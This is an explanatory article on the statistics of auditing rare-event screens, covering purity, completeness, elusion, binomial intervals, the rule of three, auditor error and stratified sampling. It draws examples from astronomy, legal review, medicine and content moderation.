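# Estimating the contamination and completeness of a rare-event screen from an audited subsample

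## What a rare-event screen is and what an audit of it measures

A rare-event screen picks out suspected members of a rare class from a population too large to inspect by hand. A classifier gives each item a score, and the screen flags every item whose score is above a threshold. Some flagged items will not belong to the class, and some members of the class will score too low to be flagged. An audit is a check of a subsample of items by a slower, more reliable method. The statistical problem is to estimate from the audit how many errors of each kind the screen makes across the whole population. Astronomers, lawyers, physicians and content moderators have all worked on this problem, mostly using different names for the same few quantities.

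### A telescope and a chatbot

Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, compares each new image of the sky with an earlier one and issues a public alert for anything that has changed. It sent 800,000 alerts on its first night of issuing them, 24 February 2026, and expects to reach seven million a night. Its ten-year survey has since begun, Astronomy reported in *Vera C. Rubin Observatory begins its Legacy Survey of Space and Time*. The alerts cover asteroids, variable stars and active galactic nuclei (the flickering surroundings of black holes that are pulling in matter), so an astronomer who studies supernovae (exploding stars) needs software to sort the alerts.

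Astronomers identify an object by taking a spectrum, which spreads its light out by wavelength, but telescope time for spectra is scarce. Magill, Nicholl and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically distinguishing Rubin transients from AGN using variability metrics*, expect Rubin to find about a million new supernovae a year, and expect spectra for only a few percent of the objects it discovers. For an earlier survey with the Pan-STARRS1 telescope in Hawaii, Villar, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Supernova Photometric Classification Pipelines Trained on Spectroscopically Classified Supernovae*, count 5,235 likely supernovae, with spectra for just over 500 objects, or roughly a tenth.

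A company that runs a chatbot has a similar problem with conversations. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.05 percent contain signs of suicidal thinking. For that work, psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 model responses, a lot of reading that still covered only a tiny sample of the traffic.

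In both cases, an event is an item that truly belongs to the rare class, and an item's reference label is the auditor's verdict on it. For convenience, the definitions below treat reference labels as the truth. This assumption is fairly generous for conversations, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### The four cells

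Suppose a population of 1,000,000 items contains 1,000 events. The screen flags 2,000 items, and 800 of them are events. It therefore flags 1,200 non-events, misses 200 events, and leaves 997,800 non-events unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Non-events | 1,200 | 997,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Many textbooks call the 800 flagged events true positives, the 1,200 flagged non-events false positives, the 200 missed events false negatives and the 997,800 unflagged non-events true negatives. Whoever runs the screen knows the bottom row without an audit, because it only requires counting flags. An audit has to estimate the four inner cells, and every measure of the screen's performance is a ratio calculated from them.

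| Quantity | Definition | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | Share of flagged items that are events | 800 / 2,000 = 40% | Precision, positive predictive value |
| Contamination | Share of flagged items that are not events | 1,200 / 2,000 = 60% | False discovery rate |
| Completeness | Share of all events that the screen flags | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | Recall, sensitivity, efficiency |
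| False-positive rate | Share of non-events that the screen flags | 1,200 / 999,000 = 0.12% | One minus specificity |
| Elusion | Share of unflagged items that are events | 200 / 998,000 = 0.02%, about 1 in 5,000 | False omission rate |
| Prevalence | Share of the whole population that are events | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% | Base rate, richness |

Purity and completeness have the same numerator but different denominators, so neither determines the other. Villar and colleagues illustrate both with 70 out of 100. If a classifier labels 100 supernovae as Type Ia (a kind that astronomers use to measure cosmic distances) and 70 of those labels are correct, its purity is 0.7. If a sample contains 100 true Type Ia supernovae and the classifier correctly labels 70 of them, its completeness is 0.7.

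The denominator of completeness also depends on the stage of the survey at which counting starts. *Photometric SN Ia Candidates from the Three-Year SDSS-II SN Survey Data* (Sako, Bassett and colleagues, 2011) reports an "efficiency" of about 91 percent for its classifier, but counts only supernovae whose brightness measurements had already passed a set of quality cuts. The figure excludes supernovae that the survey lost before that point, so treating it as the share of all Type Ia supernovae found in the surveyed patch of sky would overstate the survey's completeness.

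The term elusion comes from legal document review, where a screen separates documents that a party must hand over from those it may set aside. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines it as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population, and Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the help page of a review program, calls it the "error rate of the discard pile". When events are rare, elusion can be very low even if the screen misses many of them. In the running example, elusion is 0.02 percent and the screen misses a fifth of the events.

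Accuracy, the share of all items that the screen sorts correctly, is an even worse measure. The example screen has an accuracy of 99.86 percent, which is lower than the 99.9 percent a screen would reach by flagging nothing.

A stricter threshold tends to give a purer sample but miss more events, as Magill and colleagues point out. A screen that flags everything has perfect completeness and a purity equal to the prevalence, here 0.1 percent. Which error matters more depends on how the flagged items are used. For telescope follow-up, *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (2025) argues that purity must be a priority, since every false candidate uses up scarce observing time. In legal review, a missed document may never be found, while a false flag takes a reviewer a few minutes to check.

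### How a false-positive rate of 0.12 percent gives 60 percent contamination

The example screen wrongly flags only about one non-event in 830, and still most of its flags are wrong. Non-events outnumber events by 999 to 1, so a tiny fraction of the non-events (1,200 items) exceeds a large fraction of the events (800 items). Writing p for prevalence, c for completeness and f for the false-positive rate, the relation is

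purity = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

When p is small, this expression depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Perfect completeness would raise the example's purity only from 40 to 45 percent, because the 1,200 false flags would remain. Reducing contamination to 10 percent at the example's original completeness would require cutting the false flags to about 89 among 999,000 non-events, a false-positive rate below 0.009 percent.

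Contamination also depends on prevalence. Suppose the same screen, with the same completeness and false-positive rate, runs on a million items that contain 100 events instead of 1,000. It flags 80 events and about 1,200 non-events, so contamination rises to 94 percent. With 100,000 events in the million, it would fall to about 1 percent. A contamination figure measured in one population therefore can't be applied to another without accounting for prevalence.

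People who run such systems often encounter this problem. OpenAI compares its detectors to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. (With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would flag about a hundred healthy people for every sick one.) Pinterest uses a language model to label sampled posts for policy violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1 percent of posts violate policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes roughly half of all measured positives false.

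*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that uses language models as judges to label its own product's outputs. As the product improved and real failures became rare, a false-positive rate as low as 1 percent was enough for false flags to far outnumber real failures and overwhelm the analysts who read the flags. In the running example, a 1 percent rate would produce nearly 10,000 false flags alongside the 800 true ones.

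### Four ways to choose what to check

How much an audit can establish depends on how somebody picked the items in it.

The cheapest design draws at random from the flagged items alone. If an auditor checks 200 of the example's 2,000 flagged items, about 80 should be events. This estimates purity, contamination and the number of events the screen has found, but not completeness or elusion. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the flagged side, even with unlimited unlabelled data, put no useful upper limit on the events missed. A second population could have exactly the same flagged items and labels, while every one of its 998,000 unflagged items is an event. An audit of flagged items would give the same results in both populations, so no calculation on those results can tell them apart. Outside knowledge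 will normally rule out anything so extreme, but then the limit on missed events comes entirely from that knowledge and not from the audit.

An auditor can estimate all six quantities in the table by drawing random samples from both sides of the threshold. The auditor estimates purity on one side and elusion on the other, multiplies each by the known size of its pool, and uses the results to fill in the four cells. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* used roughly this method.

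In that 2026 paper, a language model flagged posts in which AI agents appeared to disclose something about their owners. Human annotators confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts, a purity of 77.2 percent, and found 6 missed disclosures among 361 unflagged posts.

The paper calls the second result, 1.7 percent, a false negative rate and concludes that missed disclosures are rare. That term usually means the share of events that the screen misses, or one minus completeness. The annotators measured elusion, the share of unflagged items that are events, and the two can differ greatly. If the unflagged pool of the running example had an elusion of 1.7 percent, it would hold about 17,000 events against the 800 that the screen found, and completeness would be under 5 percent. Calculating completeness from the 6 in 361 also requires the sizes of the flagged and unflagged pools.

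Sampling both flagged and unflagged items is sound but requires many checks when events are rare. At an elusion of 1 in 5,000, a random sample of 500 unflagged items contains no events about nine times in ten, so the width of the interval around the estimate matters more than the estimate. A single random sample from the whole population has the same weakness, since 1,000 checks would find one event on average.

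An auditor can make better use of the checks by weighting the draw by score, so that likely events enter the audit more often. Each item then has an inclusion probability, the chance that the draw would select it. The auditor has to know this probability for the audited items and keep it above zero for every item in the population. Weighting each audited item by the inverse of its probability corrects for the unequal selection, so the audit can estimate the same quantities as random samples from both sides. Dobi and colleagues use this design to estimate prevalence at Pinterest every day. They favour posts with many views and high risk scores, and add a small floor to the weights so that posts with low scores keep some chance of selection. They estimate the share of views that went to violating posts, which can differ a good deal from the share of posts that are violating.

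Very often, though, the audit consists of whatever happened to be checked. Astronomers take spectra of the candidates that looked promising, and moderators read the posts that users reported. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. The results of such an audit apply only to the items checked, unless we assume something about how those items resemble the rest.

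An audited subsample can also be unrepresentative without anyone intending it. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an author re-annotated a tenth of each sample that a language-model judge had labelled, taking the first rows of each file instead of a random draw. In one sample, five of the seven true positives were in the first 22 rows. True positives therefore made up about 23 percent of those rows, against 8.1 percent of the full sample, and the paper warns that the agreement between author and judge on that slice is not representative.

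### When the labels come from a different population

Distribution shift is any difference between the population the labels came from and the population the estimate is applied to. Three kinds have their own names.

Label shift means that prevalence changes but events and non-events each look the same as before. In the example, the million items might contain 100 events instead of 1,000.

Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes, but the chance that an item with given features is an event stays the same. For example, a survey may take spectra mainly of bright supernova candidates and then run the screen on faint ones. In the sample used by Sako and colleagues, candidates with spectra had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30, compared with about 10 for those without. This was not purely covariate shift, because the survey team also gave priority to candidates that looked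 like Type Ia supernovae.

Concept shift is a change in the chance that an item with given features is an event. For example, a company might change its definition of an unsafe reply, so that a reply that was considered safe last month now counts as an event.

OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies (the written guides that define each kind of sensitive conversation) and as its users' behaviour changes. Changing a taxonomy is a concept shift, but a change in users' behaviour could be any of the three kinds of shift, and old labels alone are not enough to tell which.

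## Theory: purity and completeness from a random audit

Purity is fairly easy to estimate because flagged pools are small and events are usually common in them. Completeness also depends on the unflagged pool, where an auditor can check thousands of items without finding an event. The binomial distribution applies in both cases, but at the sample sizes most auditors can manage, it gives a usable interval for purity and a very wide one for completeness.

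### Purity

Suppose an auditor draws n items at random from the flagged pool and finds x events. If the pool is much larger than the sample, every draw has the same chance P of being an event, where P is the purity, and x follows a binomial distribution:

chance of x events = C(n, x) · P^x · (1 − P)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways of choosing x items from n. The estimate of P is x/n, the value that makes the observed count most likely, and it equals P on average over repeated audits. The standard error of x/n, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(P(1 − P)/n). In the running example, 80 events in 200 checks give an estimate of 40 percent with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

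The textbook 95 percent interval, called the Wald interval, puts x/n in place of P in the standard error and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 80 in 200 it runs from 33.2 to 46.8 percent, which is fine, but it can fail badly when the true share is small, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001). They calculated its coverage, the fraction of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. With a true share of 0.5 percent, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 percent at 591 checks and then drops to 79.2 percent at 592. If a sample contains no events, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though such a sample doesn't prove that there are none.

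Wilson's remedy, from 1927, is to leave P itself in the standard error. The interval then consists of every value of P that satisfies

|x/n − P| ≤ z√(P(1 − P)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in P, and its two roots are the ends of the Wilson interval. Writing r for x/n, they are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] · √(r(1 − r) + z²/(4n)).

For 80 in 200, the interval is centred at 40.2 percent with a half-width of 6.7 points, so purity is between about 33.5 and 46.9 percent, and contamination is between about 53.1 and 66.5 percent.

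Clopper and Pearson (1934) used the binomial probabilities without a normal approximation. Their lower limit is the purity at which 80 or more events would turn up in only 2.5 percent of audits, and the upper limit is the purity at which 80 or fewer would. Coverage never falls below 95 percent but is often well above it, so the intervals are longer than they need to be. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative", and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra length and the extra checks the method requires.

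A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of P was before the audit, and updates it with the results. A beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is convenient because finding x events in n checks updates it to Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The middle 95 percent of the updated distribution is a 95 percent interval for P. Setting a = b = 1 makes all values of P equally likely before the audit. The Jeffreys prior, a = b = 1/2, puts more weight near 0 and 1.

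| 95% interval | 80 events in 200 | 0 events in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 33.2% to 46.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 33.5% to 46.9% | 0% to 0.19% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 33.2% to 47.1% | 0% to 0.18% |
| Jeffreys | 33.4% to 46.9% | 0% to 0.13% |

Any of these intervals would do for purity in the example, but the choice matters more for elusion. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer and find both good for larger ones, but the coverage of the Jeffreys interval drops sharply when the true share is very close to zero. They fix this by replacing its upper limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit when the count is zero. Audits of unflagged items often end with a count of zero, so Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice there.

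All of these methods assume that the pool is much larger than the sample. In the example, the auditor checked a tenth of the 2,000 flagged items, sampling without replacement, so the true uncertainty is about 5 percent smaller than the table shows. Checking all 2,000 would give the exact purity, apart from labelling mistakes.

### Completeness as a ratio

Completeness needs an estimate of the events on each side of the threshold. Let N₁ and N₀ be the sizes of the flagged and unflagged pools, n₁ and n₀ the numbers of items checked in each, and x₁ and x₀ the events found. Then

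F = N₁x₁/n₁ estimates the flagged events,

M = N₀x₀/n₀ estimates the missed events, and

completeness = F/(F + M).

The audit of 200 flagged items gives F = 800. To estimate M, suppose the auditor checks 2,000 of the 998,000 unflagged items. Each event found in that sample adds 499 to the estimate of M. The true elusion is about 1 in 5,000, so the auditor should find 0.4 missed events on average. If F is exactly 800, the possible results are as follows.

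| Misses found | Chance | Estimated missed events | Estimated completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 499 | 62% |
| 2 | 5% | 998 | 44% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 1,497 or more | 35% or less |

No possible result of this audit gives the true completeness of 80 percent. The estimate of the number of missed events, M, averages the true value of 200, but the estimate of completeness averages about 86 percent. Completeness falls less steeply as M grows, so the occasional large overestimates of M lower the average completeness by less than the many estimates of zero raise it.

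The bias can be large even when events are much more common. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), Webber describes a search that retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant documents among 100,000 others. True completeness is 25 percent, but the estimate averages 31 percent when 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents are checked. Webber also points out that anyone who reports only the point estimate has a perverse incentive to check fewer unflagged items, since a smaller sample is less likely to contain a missed event.

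### Finding no misses

Two audits in three in the running example find nothing in the unflagged sample. To see what such a result is worth, write e for the elusion. The chance of finding no events in n random checks is (1 − e)^n, and the 95 percent upper limit on e is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply it, for samples above 30, whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero. It is a one-sided limit. The two-sided intervals in the first table leave 2.5 percent in the upper tail, which gives about 3.7/n.

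If 2,000 checks find no missed events, elusion could still be as high as 0.15 percent. The unflagged pool could then contain up to about 1,500 missed events, so completeness could be as low as 800/2,300, or about 35 percent, even though the point estimate from the same audit is 100 percent.

When events are rare, finding no missed events in a sample barely distinguishes a good screen from a mediocre one. The 2,000 checks would find none 92 percent of the time if completeness were 95 percent, 67 percent of the time if it were 80 percent, and 20 percent of the time if it were 50 percent. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes the same difficulty in a search for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. A rare feature will probably be absent from a small set of normal samples even if normal tissue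 contains it. Applying the 3/n limit cut the number of candidates with well-supported absence from 981 to 8.

The rule can also give the audit size needed to show that completeness is above a target. The auditor works out how many missed events the target allows, converts that number to an elusion, and divides 3 by it. The last column below gives the chance that an audit of that size would find no missed events in the example screen, whose true completeness is 80 percent.

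| Lower limit wanted for completeness | Missed events it allows | Unflagged items to check, finding none | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 3,740 | 47% |
| 70% | 343 | 8,730 | 17% |
| 80% | 200 | 14,970 | 5% |
| 90% | 89 | 33,700 | 0.1% |

So an audit that relies on finding no misses can only certify a screen that is much better than the target. The calculation also assumes that the sample size is fixed in advance, because checking the results repeatedly changes the odds. If the audit does find misses, the auditor needs to find enough of them to estimate the total number. In the example, the auditor would have to check about 125,000 unflagged items to find 25 misses, which would put completeness between roughly 74 and 87 percent. The audit can be smaller if the sample favours items that are likely to be events.

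A limit of 3/n is easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators have companies use it to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody observed in the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the listed frequency of such a side effect can end up higher than its real one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Limits for separate parts of a pool therefore shouldn't be added together. Suppose the auditor had split the unflagged pool into ten equal parts and checked 200 items in each, again finding nothing. The limit for each part would be 1.5 percent, or about 1,500 events, and the ten limits would add up to 15,000, whereas the pooled sample of 2,000 items gives a limit of 1,500 for the whole pool.

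Bayesian methods avoid that mistake by carrying a whole distribution through the calculation, but they make the choice of prior important. With no misses in 2,000 checks, a uniform prior on elusion gives a median completeness of about 70 percent and a 95 percent lower limit of 35 percent. The Jeffreys prior gives 88 and 45 percent from the same data, though both priors are supposed to be neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes such conflicts as a reason to use an informative prior, which represents what people know, instead of a neutral or deliberately cautious one. An earlier audit of the same screen would be a good source for an informative prior if the population hasn't changed much. Without a source like that, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior, and anyone reporting it should say which prior they used.

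A full interval for completeness must also allow for sampling error in the flagged events. Webber tested nine methods on simulated collections modelled on legal document review, with between 0.3 and 11.5 percent of the documents relevant. Three versions of the normal approximation, with nominal coverage of 95 percent, had actual coverage of 83 to 90 percent. A method that treated completeness as a simple binomial share, ignoring the different sampling rates for flagged and unflagged documents, had coverage of 70 percent.

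Webber recommends a simulation method. It draws a plausible number of flagged events given the flagged sample, then a plausible number of missed events given the unflagged sample, and calculates completeness from the pair. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. The prior resembles the Jeffreys prior but allows for pools of finite size. Coverage averaged 95 percent in the legal simulations. On real data from the 2009 legal track of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems, one team's completeness was 77.8 percent. A normal approximation gave an interval of 48.5 to 107 percent, while Webber's method gave 45.1 to 92.8 percent. The rarest events in the legal simulations were three times as common as those in the running example, so the simulations don't quite include the hardest cases.

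### What flagged items alone can still give

Many audits include no unflagged items. *Newborn screening for Tyrosinemia type 1 using succinylacetone* reviews tests for a rare inherited disease. In four of the studies it covers, laboratories screened 856,671 people, and all eight positive results were correct, a purity of 100 percent. With only eight positives, however, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends down to 63 percent. Nobody followed up the babies who tested negative, so the reviewers could not calculate completeness.

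They could have compared it between two tests used on the same babies. If screen A finds F_A of the E events in a population and screen B finds F_B, then

completeness of A / completeness of B = (F_A/E)/(F_B/E) = F_A/F_B.

In *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, Coibion et al. (1994) compared cervical screening tests in a way that cancels the unknown total, because women who screened negative did not have the biopsy that would have determined their status.

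The same ratio can be used to compare two thresholds on one screen. Suppose a stricter threshold in the running example keeps 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged items, and an audit finds that those 1,000 contain 600 of the 800 events. Purity rises from 40 to 60 percent, and completeness falls to three quarters of its earlier value. The auditor can't tell whether completeness fell from 80 to 60 percent or from 40 to 30 percent, but the ratio may be enough to choose between the thresholds.

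A second screen can also give an upper bound on completeness. If it finds 80 events that the first screen missed, the population contains at least 880 events, and the first screen's completeness is at most 800/880, or 91 percent. It would be wrong to treat this bound as an estimate. In the running example, both screens missed another 120 events, so the first screen's true completeness is 80 percent. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* analyses medical trials in which investigators make a similar mistake by counting only the cases they observed. A case that both tests miss, and that no doctor diagnoses during follow-up, is left out of the denominator.

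The ratio F_A/F_B also depends on both screens being applied to the same number of events. This is always true when they run on the same items, but may not be in a trial that assigns each person to one test or the other, as van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (2021). Their example is a cervical screening trial that compared self-collected samples with samples taken by a clinician. More women withdrew from the clinician group, and women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk of disease, so the remaining groups may have contained different shares of cases.

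Their solution is to give the other test to everyone whose first test was positive, then divide the share of B's confirmed cases that A also flags by the share of A's confirmed cases that B also flags. Each share comes from one group, so a difference in prevalence between the groups no longer distorts the ratio. An operator who ran two screens on different weeks of data could do the same by running each screen over the events the other found. Small counts remain a problem. In simulations with prevalences of 1 percent in one group and 0.5 percent in the other, a normal-approximation test based on this ratio gave false positives up to 12.5 percent of the time, against an intended 5 percent.

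### Dividing the checks between the pools

When an audit covers both pools, someone has to decide how many checks each one gets. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for Yahoo Mail, where classifiers sort messages into categories such as travel and invoices. Staff had to label a fresh sample for every round of monitoring, and the company wanted to estimate purity and completeness to within 5 points each. In the paper's illustrative example, a random sample of 5,000 emails contained 160 that were flagged, 138 of them correctly, and another 108 that should have been flagged but were not. Estimated purity was 86.3% (±5.3 points) and estimated completeness was 56.1% (±6.2 points).

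For purity, the margin of error depends only on the number of flagged items checked and shrinks steadily as that number grows. Completeness depends on the ratio M/F, and so on both samples. Write Ω₁ for the odds that a flagged item is an event, P/(1 − P), and Ω₀ for the same odds among unflagged items, e/(1 − e). The variance of the logarithm of the estimated ratio is approximately

1/(n₁Ω₁) + 1/(n₀Ω₀).

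With the total number of checks fixed, moving one check from the unflagged to the flagged sample reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two effects balance, which happens at

n₁/n₀ = √(Ω₀/Ω₁).

Shang and colleagues express this as an over-sampling ratio, the sampling rate for flagged items divided by the rate for unflagged ones. Its best value is s* = (N₀/N₁)√(Ω₀/Ω₁).

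For the Yahoo example, s* is about 1.82, which means checking 284 flagged and 4,716 unflagged emails. By Shang and colleagues' formulas, the margins become 4.0 points for purity and 4.8 for completeness. Over-sampling contributes little to the improvement in completeness, because an auditor who sampled both pools at the same rate but used their known sizes in the estimate would also get 4.8 points. The completeness margin changes little near the optimum, so over-sampling flagged items further widens it only slightly. Shang and colleagues generally recommend doing so because it makes the purity estimate much more precise.

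In the running example, Ω₁ is 0.667 and Ω₀ is 0.0002, so the best split for estimating completeness is one flagged item for every 58 unflagged ones. With a budget of 2,200 checks, that means 37 flagged and 2,163 unflagged items. But the formula uses a normal approximation, which needs at least 5 to 10 items in each of the four cells, and this audit would find only 0.4 misses on average. Finding about ten would take a budget of nearly 50,000 checks. The table compares three ways of allocating that budget, assuming that the audit finds exactly the expected numbers.

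| Flagged items checked | Unflagged items checked | Margin for purity | 95% interval for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (same rate in both pools) | 49,900 | ±9.6 points | 67% to 89% |
| 852 (best for completeness) | 49,148 | ±3.3 points | 68% to 88% |
| 2,000 (the whole flagged pool) | 48,000 | None | 68% to 88% |

Checking every flagged item removes the sampling error from purity and does not visibly change the completeness interval. The formulas alone don't show this because they assume both pools are unlimited. When the flagged pool is this small compared with the budget, there is little reason to sample it rather than check all of it.

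The optimum also depends on purity and elusion, which the audit is meant to measure. Shang and colleagues take rough values from tests made before a classifier goes live. For an auditor without such values, Webber found that allocating 20 percent of the checks to the retrieved documents and 80 percent to the rest gave nearly the narrowest completeness interval over a range of search quality. In those calculations, however, the search retrieved 10 percent of the collection, whereas the example screen flags 0.2 percent. Webber also warns that this split checks too few retrieved documents to estimate purity accurately.

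Shang and colleagues' completeness intervals had coverage of 93.6 to 96.1 percent in simulations. Every simulated audit was expected to find at least nine misses, so the result is not evidence that the intervals work for audits that find one or none.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat the auditor's labels as correct. Suppose the auditor wrongly labels 0.1 percent of non-events as events and makes no other errors. The 200 flagged items include about 120 non-events, so the expected number of mistakes there is 0.12, and the purity estimate hardly changes. The 2,000 unflagged items are nearly all non-events. They produce 2 false misses on average, on top of the 0.4 real ones, so about five out of six reported misses would be false. An expected count of 2.4 misses scales up to about 1,200 missed events, which gives an estimated completeness of 40 percent when the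 true value is 80 percent.

A larger sample does not help. If the auditor wrongly accepts a share a of non-events and overlooks a share b of events, the measured elusion settles at

e(1 − b) + a(1 − e),

however many items the auditor checks. With e at 0.02 percent and a at 0.1 percent, that is 0.12 percent, six times the true value. An audit of 100,000 items would give a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

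Events that the auditor overlooks distort the estimates less, at least if the auditor overlooks the same share on both sides of the threshold. F and M then shrink by the same factor, so completeness stays the same, while purity comes out too low. In practice the events that a screen missed are probably less obvious, so an auditor may well overlook more of them. Finding no missed events in the sample is then weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero side effects to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, how many patients took part and for how long. If the auditor recognises only half of the missed events, the limit of 3/n becomes 6/n, and the lower limit on completeness in the example drops from 35 to 21 percent.

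In principle the auditor's error rates can be subtracted out. Solving the expression above for e gives

e = (measured elusion − a)/(1 − a − b).

But the rate a has to be known very precisely. An uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points in a makes the number of missed events uncertain by about 100, so completeness could be anywhere from 73 to 89 percent. To measure a rate of 0.1 percent that precisely, the auditor would have to label about 380,000 items already known to be non-events.

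A second reading takes far less work, because only the reported misses need it. There are two or three of these in the example, so even a slow and expensive expert could read them. If the second reader also accepts one non-event in a thousand, and the two readers' mistakes are independent, the expected number of false misses falls from 2 to 0.002. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because a careful reader is more likely to accept a non-event that another careful reader has accepted. If the second reader agrees with half of the first reader's false calls, one false miss remains on average, which is still more than the 0.4 real ones. Keeping false misses down to a tenth of the real ones would take a procedure that accepts no more than one non-event in 50,000.

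Re-reading only the reported misses also does not correct the opposite error, because the second reader never sees an event that the first reader dismissed. Finding those events would require reading all 2,000 items twice. If the auditor applies the second reading only to the unflagged sample, missed events have to meet a stricter standard than flagged ones, which raises the completeness estimate. The events in the flagged sample should go through the same two readings, preferably by readers who do not know which pool an item came from.

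When readers disagree, a more senior expert can adjudicate. In the TREC legal track, competing teams could appeal against labels, and an authority on each topic ruled on the disputed documents. Appeals cover only labels that somebody has a reason to contest, and an error that two readers share never goes to the adjudicator. Some items are also borderline under the definition of an event, and another expert could reasonably rule the other way. When the estimate of missed events rests entirely on one or two items, one such ruling can move completeness in the running example from 100 to 62 percent.

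## Theory: audits that sample likely events more heavily

Missed events are rarely spread evenly over the unflagged pool. Many score just below the threshold, so an auditor who checks more items there will find more misses than by sampling uniformly with the same effort. The rest of the pool then gets fewer checks, so misses there are harder to rule out.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

Let y_i be 1 if item i is an event and 0 otherwise, and let π_i be its inclusion probability. The auditor estimates the number of events by adding up y_i/π_i over the audited items. An event that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 events, because on average 49 such events are left out of the audit for each one selected.

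To see why this works, let s_i be 1 if the draw selects item i and 0 otherwise. The average of s_i over repeated draws is π_i, so

average of Σ s_i y_i/π_i = Σ π_i y_i/π_i = Σ y_i,

which is the true number of events. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probabilities cancel item by item, so the estimate is right on average whatever probabilities the auditor chose, as long as every event had some chance of selection.

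The classifier's score affects only the choice of π_i, so a poor score can make the estimated total very noisy but can't bias it. If the draw selects each item independently, the variance is the sum of (1 − π_i)/π_i over all events. An event with a 1 in 50 chance of selection adds 49 to the variance, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance adds 999. Completeness is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate still has the kind of bias described earlier, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of checks.

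### Splitting the unflagged pool by score

Stratified sampling is the simplest way to vary the probabilities. The auditor divides the pool into strata, here by score, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum h has N_h items, an elusion of e_h and n_h checks that find x_h events, then

M = Σ N_h x_h/n_h, with variance Σ N_h² e_h(1 − e_h)/n_h.

Suppose 150 of the 200 misses in the running example are among the 20,000 unflagged items with the highest scores, and the other 50 are among the remaining 978,000. Elusion is then 0.75 percent in the high-score stratum and about 0.005 percent in the low-score one. The table shows four ways of dividing 2,000 checks between the strata. Its last column gives the 95 percent upper limit on misses in the low-score stratum if the auditor finds none there.

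| High-score checks | Low-score checks | Standard error of M | Limit on low-score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (in proportion to size) | 1,960 | 315 | 1,500 |
| 396 (optimal) | 1,604 | 195 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 228 | 2,900 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 496 | 14,500 |

A uniform sample of the whole pool has a standard error of 316, so stratifying without changing the sampling rates barely improves precision. Splitting the checks equally across the strata reduces the standard error to 228. The variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to N_h√(e_h(1 − e_h)), a rule called Neyman allocation. In the example, this rule assigns four fifths of the checks to the low-score stratum, even though only a quarter of the misses are there, because each miss found there represents hundreds of others.

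If the score were useless, the high-score stratum would contain only a proportional share of the misses, about 4 of the 200. The equal split would still give an estimate of 200 on average, but its standard error would be 438, well above that of uniform sampling.

The equal split also gives a worse upper limit. For the low-score stratum alone, the limit is about 2,900, nearly twice the 1,500 that uniform sampling gives for the whole unflagged pool. Reducing it to 1,500 would take about 1,950 low-score checks, almost the entire budget.

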